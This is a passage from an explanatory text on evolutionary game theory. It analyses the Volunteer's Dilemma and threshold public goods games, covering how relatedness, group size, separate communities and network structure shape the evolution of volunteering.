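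Archetti uses the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* as an example of a sacrifice so great that volunteering requires relatedness. When the cells starve, they gather and form a stalk with a ball of spores on top, and the cells in the stalk die. The cells in a group are typically related. Peña and colleagues suggest that the shirker's dilemma may fit this case better, because the number of spores the stalk has to hold up may be what matters.

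### When the group needs several volunteers

Suppose now that the group gets the good only if at least k members volunteer. One player's choice then matters in exactly one situation, when k − 1 of the n − 1 co-players volunteer. With fewer, the good fails anyway, and with more, it arrives anyway. If x is the share of volunteers in a randomly mixed population, the probability of this situation is

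π(x) = C(n−1, k−1)·x^(k−1)·(1 − x)^(n−k),

where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 volunteers from n − 1 co-players. Game theorists call π the pivot probability. Volunteering pays when b·π(x) exceeds c, so any mixture must satisfy π(x) = c/b. For k = 1 this reduces to (1 − x)^(n−1) = c/b, the condition from the basic game.

The two cases differ most when volunteers are rare. A rare volunteer is almost always pivotal when k = 1, but almost never when k ≥ 2, because it has nobody to complete the job with. It then loses c and gains nothing, so volunteers can't invade, however large b/c is. In this respect, the game with k ≥ 2 resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma.

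If k is less than n, the pivot probability is also close to zero when almost everyone volunteers. In between, it rises to a single peak at x = (k − 1)/(n − 1). Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, use the height of this peak as the critical cost. If c/b is above the critical cost, no mixture exists and volunteering dies out from any starting point. If c/b is below it, there are two mixtures, one on each side of the peak.

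With five players and a threshold of two, π(x) = 4x(1 − x)³, which peaks at 0.422 when x = 0.25, so b/c must exceed about 2.37 for volunteers to persist. In the running example b/c is 3.33, and the two mixtures are at 10.4 and 45 per cent volunteers. Below 10.4 per cent, volunteers are pivotal too rarely and disappear. Between the two values, volunteering earns a higher payoff than holding back, so it spreads. Above 45 per cent, volunteers are superfluous too often, so their share falls. The mixture at 45 per cent is therefore stable, and the one at 10.4 per cent is unstable.

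At the stable mixture, groups fail 26 per cent of the time and the average payoff is 6.08, compared with a failure rate of 22 per cent and an average payoff of 7 in a group of five that needs only one volunteer. Volunteers are no longer certain to earn b − c, because they sometimes act alone and waste their effort.

A temporary rise in the cost of volunteering can eliminate volunteers permanently. Archetti and Scheuring (2011) describe this in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* for groups of three that need two volunteers, where the mixtures are at x = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2c/b). If c/b rises above one half, both mixtures vanish and volunteers die out. The mixtures reappear when c/b falls again, but a population that has lost its volunteers does not regain them.

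The required b/c is highest for thresholds in the middle. In a group of twenty, b/c must exceed 1 for k = 1, about 2.6 for k = 2, about 5.5 for k = 10, and about 2.6 again for k = 19. Archetti attributes the poor results of intermediate thresholds to wasted volunteering, which happens when too few others volunteer or when more than enough do. There can't be too many volunteers when k = n, the game in which everyone has to help move the piano. In that game, non-volunteers can't spread in a population of volunteers if b exceeds c, and the only equilibrium that mixes the two is unstable.

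Relatedness divides the minimum b/c by the same factor as before, 1 + r(n − 1). For five half-siblings who need two volunteers, this factor is 2, so b/c need only exceed 1.19. In the running example, the unstable mixture falls from 10.4 to 4.3 per cent and the stable one rises from 45 to 60 per cent.

Under Archetti's formula, rare volunteers still can't invade, but the formula again applies to relatives who randomize independently. Individuals that always volunteer do better here because they can share a group with relatives who also always volunteer. If a rare volunteer has probability r of living in a group made up entirely of volunteers, and is otherwise the only volunteer in its group, it earns rb − c on average. It can therefore invade when rb exceeds c, the same condition as in the donation game.

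### Raising the damage from failure

Archetti's brinkmanship proposal works better in these games than in the basic one. In his notation, failure cuts everyone's payoff from 1 to 1 − *a*. When only one volunteer is needed (*k* = 1), raising *a* leaves the average payoff at 1 − *c*, because one volunteer always secures the good.

With k = 2 and n = 5, a volunteer suffers the damage if none of its four co-players volunteers, so it earns 1 − c − a(1 − x)⁴ on average. At equilibrium, 4ax(1 − x)³ equals c. Substituting this into the volunteer's payoff gives

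1 − c − c(1 − x)/(4x).

The last term is the volunteer's average loss from acting alone, and it shrinks as volunteers become more common. Greater damage raises x at the stable mixture, so it also raises the payoff. With c = 0.3, tripling the damage a from 1 to 3 raises the share of volunteers from 45 to 67 per cent and cuts failures from 26 to 4.6 per cent. Each failure does three times the harm, but failures become less than a fifth as common, and the average payoff rises from 0.61 to 0.66.

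The gain is limited because even a volunteer who never acts in vain earns only 1 − c, or 0.7. A group could do better by reducing the damage. If a were 0.1, nobody would volunteer and everyone would earn 0.9. Brinkmanship helps only a population that already faces serious damage and has enough volunteers. In a population without volunteers, raising a from 1 to 3 lowers everyone's payoff from 0 to −2, though it also cuts the share of volunteers needed for recovery from 10.4 to 2.7 per cent.

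Archetti argues that natural selection could favour brinkmanship. A mutant that increases the damage harms every member of its group equally, so it loses nothing relative to them, and groups with greater damage end up with higher fitness. His example is a group of people who discard waste that any of them could clean up. If one person made their own waste more toxic, everyone would have a stronger reason to clean up, provided everyone knew about it.

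This is plausible where individuals notice the danger and respond to it. It is much less plausible where genes fix the rate of volunteering, because the rate then changes only over evolutionary time, as Archetti accepts. Until it changes, the mutant's group fails as often as other groups and suffers more from each failure. In the example above, its members would lose an average of 0.77 to failures, compared with 0.26 for members of other groups. If individuals compete across the whole population, as his argument requires, selection would remove the mutant long before volunteering could increase.

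### From the linear game to the Volunteer's Dilemma

In a threshold game, the benefit appears all at once when k individuals volunteer. Archetti and Scheuring place such games in a family in which the benefit follows an S-shaped curve as the number of volunteers grows. One parameter sets where the curve is steepest, and another sets how steep it is there. The game becomes the linear public goods game as the curve flattens into a straight line, and a threshold game as it steepens into a step. The Volunteer's Dilemma is the threshold game with k = 1. They argue that stable mixtures are typical of the games between these extremes, and that biologists have wrongly treated the linear Prisoner's Dilemma, a special case, as typical.

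A simpler family of games, taken from Hauert and colleagues, lets us test this with exact numbers. Each additional volunteer adds w times as much to everyone's benefit as the one before. Suppose ten volunteers together produce a good worth 10 to each member, and volunteering costs 3. If w = 1, every volunteer adds 1 and the game is linear. If w = 0, the first volunteer adds 10 and the rest add nothing, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

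Let v be what the first volunteer adds, which is 10(1 − w)/(1 − w¹⁰). Every co-player who volunteers multiplies the value of a player's own contribution by w, and each does so with probability x. The average value of contributing is therefore v[1 − (1 − w)x]^(n−1), and setting this equal to c gives the stable mixture:

x* = [1 − (c/v)^(1/(n−1))]/(1 − w).

| w | Added by the first volunteer | Volunteers at equilibrium |
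|---|---|---|
| 0 (Volunteer's Dilemma) | 10 | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 11.1% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 8.0% |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | none |
| 1 (linear game) | 1 | none |

The numbers support much of the argument. Up to about w = 0.5, the share of volunteers is almost the same as in the Volunteer's Dilemma, although later volunteers still add to the benefit. But the mixture disappears at about w = 0.71, where the first volunteer's contribution stops covering its cost. Between w = 0.71 and w = 1, cooperation dies out even though the benefit is still a curve. Halving the cost to 1.5 raises the limit to about 0.91, so whether a mixture persists depends on the cost as well as the shape of the benefit curve.

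The sign-change rule proved by Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke extends this test to benefit curves of other shapes. If each volunteer adds less than the one before, the gain from volunteering can change only from positive to negative as volunteering becomes more common, which gives one stable mixture. If each adds more, the gain can change only from negative to positive, so the only mixture is unstable and the population ends up with either all volunteers or none. On an S-shaped curve, each volunteer adds more at first and then less, so the gain can go from negative to positive and back. This allows two mixtures, as in the threshold game, or none if the cost is too high.

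A stable mixture is common in this family of games, but the curvature of the benefit curve alone doesn't guarantee one. Even when a stable mixture exists, volunteers that start out rare can't always spread enough to reach it. On an S-shaped curve, they can do so only if the first contributor gains more than it loses by contributing.

### The dispute over relatedness

In *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons*, Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020) argue that biologists rely too heavily on two explanations of cooperation. One is assortment, in which cooperators interact mostly with other cooperators, often because they are relatives. The other is enforcement, meaning punishment or reward. They argue that both solve a problem that arises only when contributions add up linearly. They know of no linear public good in nature, and cite nonlinear benefits in bacterial secretions, cancer cells' growth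 factors and wolves' hunting success. They urge researchers to measure group sizes and benefit curves instead.

They concede that assortment exists and can help, and that a high enough cost rules out any mixture in a randomly mixed population. They also accept that sterile workers in insect colonies require kin selection. But they point out that relatedness does not always improve cooperation when benefits are nonlinear. One reason may be that the fixed volunteers duplicate their relatives' efforts.

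The argument's weak step is inferring that assortment is unnecessary because no public good is linear. A benefit can be curved and still be too close to a straight line to support volunteers, as with w = 0.8 above. When the group needs several volunteers, the mixture may persist without relatives but need them to start. Archetti and colleagues call this the origin problem and note that it can disappear if the benefit rises earlier, but whether the benefit rises early enough has to be measured in each species.

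Critics of Hamilton's rule, including van Veelen (2009) in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, question whether inclusive fitness gives the right answer when effects are not additive. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* defends the method by proving that any symmetric game can be rewritten as an additive one without changing the course of selection, though the payoffs in the rewritten game may depend on how common each strategy is.

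Hamilton's rule gives Archetti's equilibrium for the Volunteer's Dilemma exactly if we take the benefit to be b·q^(n−1), the average amount that volunteering gives each member. Archetti himself derived the equilibrium with an inclusive-fitness calculation. But this benefit changes with q, so a biologist has to know the game and the state of the population before applying the rule. Archetti and Scheuring similarly object that with nonlinear goods, the b and c in Hamilton's rule are no longer measurable properties of individuals.

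Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014), in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, combine the two approaches by building many-player games into inclusive-fitness theory, so that relatedness and nonlinear benefits can act together. This seems better than choosing between them, because inclusive-fitness theory never required relatedness for acts that bring the actor a net benefit, and a volunteer that saves itself along with its group performs such an act. How often natural cooperation is of this kind remains in dispute, and mathematics can't settle the question.

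Relatedness can also matter a great deal where it isn't essential. Archetti and Scheuring write that relatedness only marginally affects how much of the good a population produces at the mixed equilibrium. That is roughly true of the fixed types above, whose failure rate falls from 26 to 22 per cent, but not of randomizing half-siblings in groups of ten, who fail 7.1 per cent of the time.

### When larger groups do better

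In the basic game, larger groups have fewer volunteers and more failures. Peña and Nöldeke (2018) prove a more general result in *Group size effects in social evolution*. If payoffs don't depend directly on group size and the number of mixtures stays the same, a larger group lowers the share of volunteers at every mixture, stable or unstable. A lower stable mixture means fewer volunteers, but a lower unstable mixture is favourable because the population needs fewer volunteers to avoid losing them all.

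Both effects appear when the group needs two volunteers. The table uses b = 10 and c = 3.

| Group size, k = 2 | Unstable mixture | Stable mixture | Failures at the stable mixture | Average payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 82% | 9% | 6.66 |
| 5 | 10% | 45% | 26% | 6.08 |
| 10 | 5% | 20% | 37% | 5.68 |
| Very large | near 0 | near 0 | 47% | 5.32 |

Volunteering is easier to establish in a group of ten than in a group of three, but the larger group succeeds less often. Nöldeke and Peña prove that when the number of required volunteers, k, is fixed and greater than 1, the success rate and average payoff at the better mixed equilibrium always fall as the group grows.

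Increasing the group size can also remove the mixtures. In an example from Peña and Nöldeke, with a threshold of four and b/c = 2.8, groups of five have two mixtures and groups of six have none. For a threshold of two, the b/c needed for mixtures to exist rises from 2 in groups of three towards 2.72 in very large groups, so the running example, with b/c = 3.33, has mixtures at every size.

Larger groups have a clear advantage when each contribution adds at least as much as the one before. If the first volunteer adds 1 to everyone's benefit, each later one adds 5, and volunteering costs 3, a player loses 2 by volunteering alone and gains 2 by joining at least one other volunteer. Volunteering therefore spreads once the chance that at least one co-player volunteers exceeds one half. The share of volunteers in the population must exceed 50 per cent for this to happen in pairs, but only 7.4 per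 cent in groups of ten. In both cases, volunteers then take over completely.

These results change if members have to divide the benefit, because each contribution then brings its contributor less as the group grows. This dilution can reinforce or oppose the first effect of group size. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) reports that in simulations of such a game, cooperation first rises with group size, then falls, then rises again. Small groups have little or no dilemma because a contributor recovers most of the cost. As groups become large, contributions eventually reinforce each other enough to outweigh the dilution.

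Relatedness can also favour large groups, since a single act then helps more relatives. In Archetti's formula with r = 0.25 and c/b = 0.3, the failure rate rises from 5.8 per cent in pairs to 9.5 per cent in groups of four, then falls to 7.1 per cent in groups of ten and 2.1 per cent in groups of fifty. These figures assume that members of a group of fifty are as closely related as members of a pair. If forty unrelated individuals join a group of ten half-siblings, each original member's average relatedness to the others drops from 0.25 to about 0.05. The formula then gives a failure rate of 8.8 per cent, up from 7.1 per cent before the newcomers arrived. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, warn that theories of group size often rest on assumptions that conflict with observation, and field biologists can check whether relatedness stays constant as groups grow.

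## Small populations and separate communities

The stable mixtures described so far arise in very large populations. Volunteers there always earn c less than non-volunteers in their own group, but they spread by earning more than non-volunteers in other groups. If individuals compete mainly within their own group, that advantage disappears, and selection works against volunteers much as it works against cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome therefore depends on b/c, on who competes with whom and, in small populations, on chance.

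### Fixation and weak selection

In a small population, a few chance deaths can eliminate a strategy even if it earns more than its rival. The rival then makes up the whole population, which biologists call fixation, and this is permanent unless mutation brings the lost strategy back. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it takes over after starting with a single individual.

A common model is the Moran process. At each step one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population, so the population size, N, stays constant. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce. If everyone is equally fit, the whole population will eventually descend from one of its present members, and each member has the same chance of being that ancestor. A neutral mutant therefore has a 1/N chance of taking over the population, called its fixation probability,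 and selection favours any mutant with a higher one. In a population of 100, selection favours a mutant with a 2 per cent chance of taking over, even though it dies out 98 per cent of the time.

Mutant volunteers among non-volunteers and mutant non-volunteers among volunteers need separate tests, because selection can favour one and oppose the other, favour both, or favour neither.

In a small population, selection can favour the spread of a strategy that earns less than its rival while rare. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, give an example from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move, competes with constant defection in a population of 80. Tit-for-tat earns less until about ten individuals use it. Yet a single tit-for-tat player is almost twice as likely as any one defector to become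 the ancestor of the whole population, because its descendants sometimes exceed ten by chance and selection then favours them.

Most of the simple rules for fixation assume weak selection, which means that the game changes an individual's chances of reproducing only slightly. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is close to zero. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) justifies this assumption on the grounds that a game is usually one of many influences on fitness. The assumption also simplifies the mathematics, because small advantages and disadvantages at different stages of a takeover can be added up.

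### When the whole population is one group

Suppose the population is a single group, so one volunteer provides the good for everyone. Whenever both types are present, non-volunteers earn b and volunteers earn b − c. A population without volunteers earns nothing, but this doesn't favor volunteering, because there is no better-off group to outcompete that population.

With two players, b = 2 and c = 1, a non-volunteer earns 2 and a volunteer earns 1. If fitness equals payoff, the non-volunteer is twice as likely to reproduce. Its offspring replaces either the volunteer, completing the takeover, or its own parent, changing nothing. The non-volunteer therefore takes over with probability 2/3 and the volunteer with probability 1/3, compared with 1/2 for a neutral mutant.

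If mutations are rare, the population nearly always consists of one type. Mutants appear equally often whether that type is volunteers or non-volunteers, but non-volunteer mutants take over twice as often as volunteer mutants. The population therefore consists entirely of non-volunteers, and goes without the good, two thirds of the time. In a very large population that forms random pairs at the same b/c, half the individuals volunteer and only a quarter of pairs go without the good.

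A population of N individuals can have N − 1 different mixes of volunteers and non-volunteers, and in each of them non-volunteers reproduce b/(b − c) times as fast as volunteers. The odds that the population consists entirely of non-volunteers rather than entirely of volunteers are therefore (b/(b − c))^(N−1) to 1. The table shows the share of time it consists entirely of non-volunteers.

| b/c | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
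|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 3.33 | 59% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 72% | 99% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 52% | 62% |

The bias fades as b/c rises because reproduction depends on the ratio of the payoffs. At b/c = 2 a non-volunteer earns twice as much as a volunteer, but at b/c = 100 it earns only 1 per cent more. A larger population strengthens the bias because the same small advantage applies at more stages. In a population of ten with b = 10 and c = 3, a single non-volunteer takes over the population 31 per cent of the time and a single volunteer 1.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if neither type had an advantage.

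The same is true when individuals randomize. Everyone in the group gets the good equally often, so two types differ in payoff only by c times the difference in how often they volunteer. The type that volunteers less is always favoured, so never volunteering beats every other strategy, including the mixed strategy that is evolutionarily stable in a very large population.

Holding back can even be spiteful in the biologist's sense, meaning that it harms both the player and others. With b = 10 and c = 3, a player who refuses to act when nobody else will gives up 7, while each of its companions loses 10. Refusing therefore keeps the player from falling 3 behind its companions, who are its only competitors.

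The payoff that distinguishes the Volunteer's Dilemma from the Prisoner's Dilemma does not change the direction of selection here. Selection also favours non-contributors in a linear public goods game in which each contributor gets back more than it puts in, because non-contributors in the same group receive the same return without contributing.

### Many separate communities

Populations are rarely a single group. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024) analyses competition at two levels in a population of M communities with Q members each. Individuals play almost entirely within their own community and only occasionally visit others. Because individuals in the model replace one another in proportion to how often they meet, nearly all replacement also happens within communities.

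The meaning of b differs between the games in this model. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, b is what each member receives. In both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, b is the total value of one contribution. The whole community divides this value in the "shared-reward" version, so each member receives b/Q from each contributor. In the "charitable" version, only the other Q − 1 members divide it. The earlier discussion of the linear public goods game instead used b for each member's share.

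For weak selection and many communities, the conditions for selection to favour cooperation, and to oppose rare defectors, are as follows.

| Game | Four replacement rules | Two other replacement rules |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | b/c > Q | b/c > Q/2 |
| Shared-reward Prisoner's Dilemma | b/c > Q | b/c > Q/2 |
| Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma | never | b/c > Q − 1 |

The two games have identical conditions, despite their differences, because of how types spread between communities. Takeovers within a community are fast compared with movement between communities, so most communities contain only one type at any given time. Either type, volunteers or non-volunteers, gains a community when one of its offspring enters a community of the other type and that offspring's descendants take over.

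Volunteers are better at sending out offspring. Members of an all-volunteer community earn b − c, while members of a community without volunteers earn zero, which gives volunteers an advantage of b − c. Non-volunteers are better at taking over once they arrive. A takeover passes through Q − 1 mixed stages, with one volunteer, two volunteers and so on, and at each stage non-volunteers earn c more. Under weak selection these differences add up to (Q − 1)c. Volunteers therefore gain communities more often than they lose them if

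b − c > (Q − 1)c,

which simplifies to b/c > Q.

Both quantities are the same in the shared-reward game. If all Q members contribute, each receives Q shares of b/Q and loses c, for a payoff of b − c. In a mixed community, contributors and non-contributors receive the same amount from the pool, so contributors end up with c less. How the benefit grows with the number of contributors doesn't matter, because everyone in the community receives it equally.

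Although the thresholds match, the shared-reward game stops being a dilemma once b/c exceeds Q, because a contributor's own share, b/Q, is then worth more than the contribution cost. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player would still rather someone else volunteered, whatever the value of b/c. Separate communities can therefore sustain volunteering in a dilemma under the first four replacement rules, but they can't do the same for contributions to a shared reward.

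The same reasoning applies to games that need several volunteers. Pires and Broom find that the condition remains b/c > Q as long as the community has enough members to reach the threshold k. In a large, randomly mixed population, rare volunteers can't spread in such games. In a separate community, however, a lone volunteer that fails to produce the good earns only c less than its companions, and under weak selection its descendants sometimes take over the community by chance. They then produce the good and compete successfully with other communities.

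#### How replacement happens

The six replacement rules differ in whether birth or death comes first and in which of the two depends on fitness. Under birth–death replacement, one of the first four rules, a fit individual reproduces and its offspring replaces one of the parent's associates. Under death–birth replacement, one of the other two, a random individual dies and its associates compete to fill its place according to their fitness.

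Death–birth replacement helps volunteers twice over. An outsider competing for a vacancy has to beat the dead individual's own community. Members of volunteer communities are better at winning places elsewhere and better at keeping outsiders out, so the advantage b − c counts double. Competition within the community is also weaker, by a factor of 1 − 1/(Q − 1). A community of two shows this most clearly: when one member dies, the other always fills the vacancy, whatever either of them earned. The condition becomes

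2(b − c) > (1 − 1/(Q − 1)) × (Q − 1)c = (Q − 2)c,

which simplifies to b/c > Q/2. In communities of five with b = 10 and c = 3, selection therefore opposes volunteering under the first four rules, since 7 is less than 12, and favours it under the other two, since 14 is more than 9.

A field biologist would find it hard to tell which rule a species follows. Because the thresholds differ by a factor of two, this alone makes the predictions uncertain by roughly that much.

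#### Contributors who get nothing back

In the charitable game, a non-contributor receives a share from every contributor, while a contributor receives one from every contributor except itself. The gap between them is therefore c + b/(Q − 1) instead of c. Over Q − 1 stages it adds up to (Q − 1)c + b, and the condition for cooperation under the first four rules becomes

b − c > (Q − 1)c + b.

This is impossible. A larger b makes cooperative communities more successful, but it helps defectors inside mixed communities by exactly the same amount. Under the other two rules, the first side counts double and the second shrinks, so b no longer cancels and the condition is b/c > Q − 1. (Pires and Broom describe this threshold as the lowest among the games without a minimum number of contributors, but their own formulas put it above Q/2 in any community of more than two.)

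With two members, the charitable game is the donation game. The two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore differ in whether contributors benefit from their own contributions. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteers always do.

#### Few communities, or strong selection

A mutant has to take over its own community before it can benefit from competition with others. This first step matters more when there are few communities. For the Volunteer's Dilemma under the first four rules, the formulas in the paper give

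b/c > 1 + (Q − 1) × M/(M − 1).

For communities of five, b/c must exceed 5 when there are very many communities, 5.4 when there are ten, and 9 when there are two. With only one community, M − 1 is zero and no ratio is high enough, which agrees with the result for a single group. The condition does not depend on how the communities are connected, provided they are nearly isolated.

The assumption of weak selection matters much more than this. Suppose every individual has some baseline fitness on top of its payoff. If the baseline is zero, communities without volunteers produce no offspring and can't colonize other communities, so volunteers win at any b/c above 1 when there are many communities. For Q = 5, b = 10 and c = 3, selection favours volunteers under the paper's exact formula whenever the baseline is below about 4.7, although b/c is only 3.33. Separate communities should therefore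 favour volunteering most when the good is vital, for example when a group starves without it. A zero baseline gives volunteers no such advantage in a single group.

### Groups that form and dissolve at random

Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, consider the opposite extreme, in which nobody has a home. Each individual goes to a random place and plays with whoever else is there, so group sizes vary and some individuals end up alone. Q now stands for the average number of individuals per place.

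In a large population, an individual has Q companions on average and is alone with probability e^(−Q), or 13.5 per cent when Q = 2. If a share x of the population volunteers, the chance that none of its companions volunteers is e^(−Qx). The advantage of volunteering is therefore

b·e^(−Qx) − c.

For a very large population in which selection outweighs chance, this gives a stable mixture when b/c is between 1 and e^Q, which is about 7.4 when Q = 2. In the running example, with b/c = 3.33, about 60 per cent volunteer. Above 7.4, volunteers take over completely, which never happens in groups of fixed size. It happens here because an individual is alone 13.5 per cent of the time, even if everyone else volunteers, and then has to produce the good itself.

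To find the fixation probabilities under weak selection, we average the mutant's advantage over all values of x. Stages when the mutant is rare count most, because most mutant lineages never get beyond them. We therefore weight each value of x by 1 − x for a volunteer mutant and by x for a non-volunteer mutant. With Q = 2, the average for a volunteer mutant is 0.284b − 0.5c, which is positive when b/c exceeds 1.76. For a non-volunteer mutant it is 0.5c − 0.149b, which is positive when b/c is below 3.37.

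Selection thus favours only non-volunteers when the value is below 1.76 and only volunteers when it is above 3.37. Between these values it favours both kinds of mutant, since each does well when rare. The running example, at 3.33, falls just inside this range. Between 1 and 1.76, rare volunteers earn more than non-volunteers, but as they spread they lose this advantage too early for selection to favour a complete takeover.

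The shared-reward Prisoner's Dilemma has a single threshold. A contributor's average share of its own contribution is b(1 − e^(−Q))/Q, which is 0.432b for Q = 2. Groups average three members from an individual's point of view, but the share is more than a third of b because contributors who are alone keep everything. Contributing is advantageous if 0.432b exceeds c, which requires b/c to exceed 2.31. This comparison doesn't depend on how many others contribute, so selection favours one type or the other but never both. One of the paper's tables omits the factor Q from this threshold, but the payoffs and the fixation results both require it. In the charitable game, cooperation never evolves in these populations under any of the six rules.

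In the Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteers can take over a population of non-volunteers at a lower b/c than contributors need in the shared-reward game, but they need a higher b/c than contributors do to prevent non-volunteers from taking over a population of volunteers.

#### Comparing mixed populations with communities

Pires and Broom recommend comparing a mixed population that averages two individuals per place with communities of three rather than two. An individual in the mixed population has two companions on average, so it experiences a mean group size of three. The next table makes this comparison for several sizes.

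| Mean group size an individual experiences | Mixed: volunteers favoured above | Mixed: non-volunteers no longer favoured above | Mixed: shared-reward contributors favoured above | Communities, both games, four rules | Communities, both games, two other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.89 | 1.58 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 3.37 | 2.31 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.12 | 13.0 | 5.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 11 | 5.56 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 11 | 5.5 |

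Under the four less favourable rules, separate communities make cooperation harder in the shared-reward game at every size, but their effect on volunteering is mixed. In communities of three or more, the threshold lies within the range where a mixed population favours both kinds of mutant. Communities then help volunteers at the upper end of this range by keeping non-volunteers from taking over, but hurt them at the lower end. Under death–birth replacement and its close relative, communities help both cooperation and volunteering at every size.

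The upper threshold for the Volunteer's Dilemma grows roughly with the square of group size, so in large groups non-volunteers can take over a population of volunteers even when b/c is very high. Neither pure population is secure, but this doesn't mean that groups usually lack volunteers.

When selection favours both kinds of mutant but is very weak, chance still moves the population from one pure state to the other. With stronger selection or more individuals, the population can stay near a mixture for a very long time before one type dies out. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, notes that these temporary mixtures often matter more in practice than the pure states that must eventually follow. The mixtures connect the fixation results with the stable equilibria of very large populations.

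Pires and Broom also calculated fixation probabilities for twelve individuals in partly separate communities, using b/c = 2, fairly strong selection and death–birth replacement. Cooperation generally did better when individuals stayed at home more, and six communities of two supported it over a wider range of conditions than four communities of three. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, both kinds of mutant often had a fixation probability above 1/12, so selection can favour both even without complete mixing or very weak selection.

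### Networks and lattices

In many populations there are no separate communities, but individuals still deal mainly with their neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues placed players of the donation game on a network. Each cooperator pays c for every neighbour and gives each of them b. Under death–birth replacement, weak selection favours cooperation if

b/c > the number of neighbours.

With b = 10 and c = 3, cooperation can evolve if individuals have three neighbours but not if they have four. The rule assumes a population much larger than the number of neighbours. In simulations with 100 and 500 individuals, it was a good approximation on several kinds of network, but less so when some individuals had far more neighbours than others.

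The reasoning behind the rule resembles the argument about communities. Suppose an individual dies and a neighbouring cooperator and defector compete for the vacancy. Cooperators' offspring settle nearby, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector and gains b from it, but it loses c for each of its neighbours. It has the advantage if b exceeds c times the number of neighbours. Under birth–death replacement, the two competitors are neighbours, so the cooperator also helps its rival. This cancels the benefit of the extra cooperating neighbour, and cooperation never evolves. If individuals either keep their strategy or imitate a neighbour in proportion to fitness, cooperation evolves only if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours plus two.

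The charitable game gives the same result in separate communities, where each member has Q − 1 regular partners and b/c must exceed Q − 1 under death–birth replacement. The rule resembles Hamilton's rule, with one divided by the number of neighbours in place of relatedness. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) later refined the count of neighbours to an "effective" number that allows for strong and weak ties. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* shows that the required b/c falls if well-connected individuals change strategies less often than others.

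#### Why clustering may not help volunteers

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that local interaction can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game, although the results above suggest that it generally helps. As Taylor and Day describe the finding, cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma form rounded clusters that protect the individuals inside. In the snowdrift game, the clusters grow thin fingers that expose cooperators to exploitation by defectors. Cooperators may then do worse than if everyone met at random.

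Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, simulated a square grid on which each individual plays two-player games with its eight nearest neighbours and sometimes copies a neighbour that earns more. They began with a small block of cooperators in the middle of a population of defectors.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survived if b/c was above about 6.7, whereas they always die out in a large population that mixes at random. Close to this limit they survived only in compact clusters, with a minimum size of about 60 individuals. (The limit is below eight, the number of neighbours, but the neighbour rule assumes weak selection and a different way of replacing strategies.)

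In the snowdrift game, a single cooperator could start an invasion, but only if b/c exceeded about 1.14. A lone cooperator earns b − c from each of its eight neighbours, while each neighbour earns b from the cooperator and nothing from anyone else. The cooperator can therefore hold its place if 8(b − c) is at least b, which means b/c must be at least 8/7, or about 1.14. In a randomly mixed population, cooperators persist whenever b/c is above 1, so at ratios between 1 and 1.14 they survive there but die out on the grid. At somewhat higher ratios, cooperators on the grid survive mostly alone or in pairs.

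A lone cooperator in the snowdrift game has the same payoff as a lone volunteer, so the 8/7 limit for a lone individual also applies to two-player Volunteer's Dilemmas on this grid. Clustering should help volunteers even less. Each additional cooperating neighbour adds b to a cooperator's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and c/2 in the snowdrift game. It adds nothing in the two-player Volunteer's Dilemma, because a volunteer earns b − c from every neighbour whatever that neighbour does. Clustering can help volunteers only by preventing non-volunteers from receiving the good.

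Hauert tested group games from the family described earlier, which includes both the linear game and the Volunteer's Dilemma. Spatial structure helped cooperation in games resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only in a limited range of conditions. In games resembling the snowdrift game, it sometimes helped but often hurt, and the size of the effect depended on the replacement rule.

Local reproduction also has a drawback in every game, because the neighbours that benefit most from a cooperator are often its closest competitors for space, and many of them are cooperators too. Taylor and Day note that this competition offsets some of the gain from clustering. Biologists therefore cannot predict whether animals or microbes will volunteer just from knowing that they live near relatives. They also need to know whether offspring compete with the individuals that shared the good or disperse to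 compete elsewhere.

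## Unequal players, shared costs and repeated play

Groups do better with exactly one volunteer than at the mixed equilibrium, but identical players who choose at the same moment have no way to settle who it will be. Diekmann notes that any theory whose answer can't depend on how the players are numbered has to pick the mixed equilibrium. Unequal costs, the chance to wait, or a history of earlier rounds can help the players settle on a volunteer. Cost sharing and rewards make failures rarer without identifying a volunteer.

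### Unequal costs and benefits

Suppose player i gains bᵢ from the good, pays cᵢ to volunteer, and holds back with probability qᵢ. Volunteering gains the player bᵢ only if all the others hold back. A player who mixes must do equally well either way, so

bᵢ × (the product of the other players' q) = cᵢ.

There are n such equations, and each q appears in n − 1 of them. Multiplying them together therefore gives the failure probability F, which is the product of all the q's:

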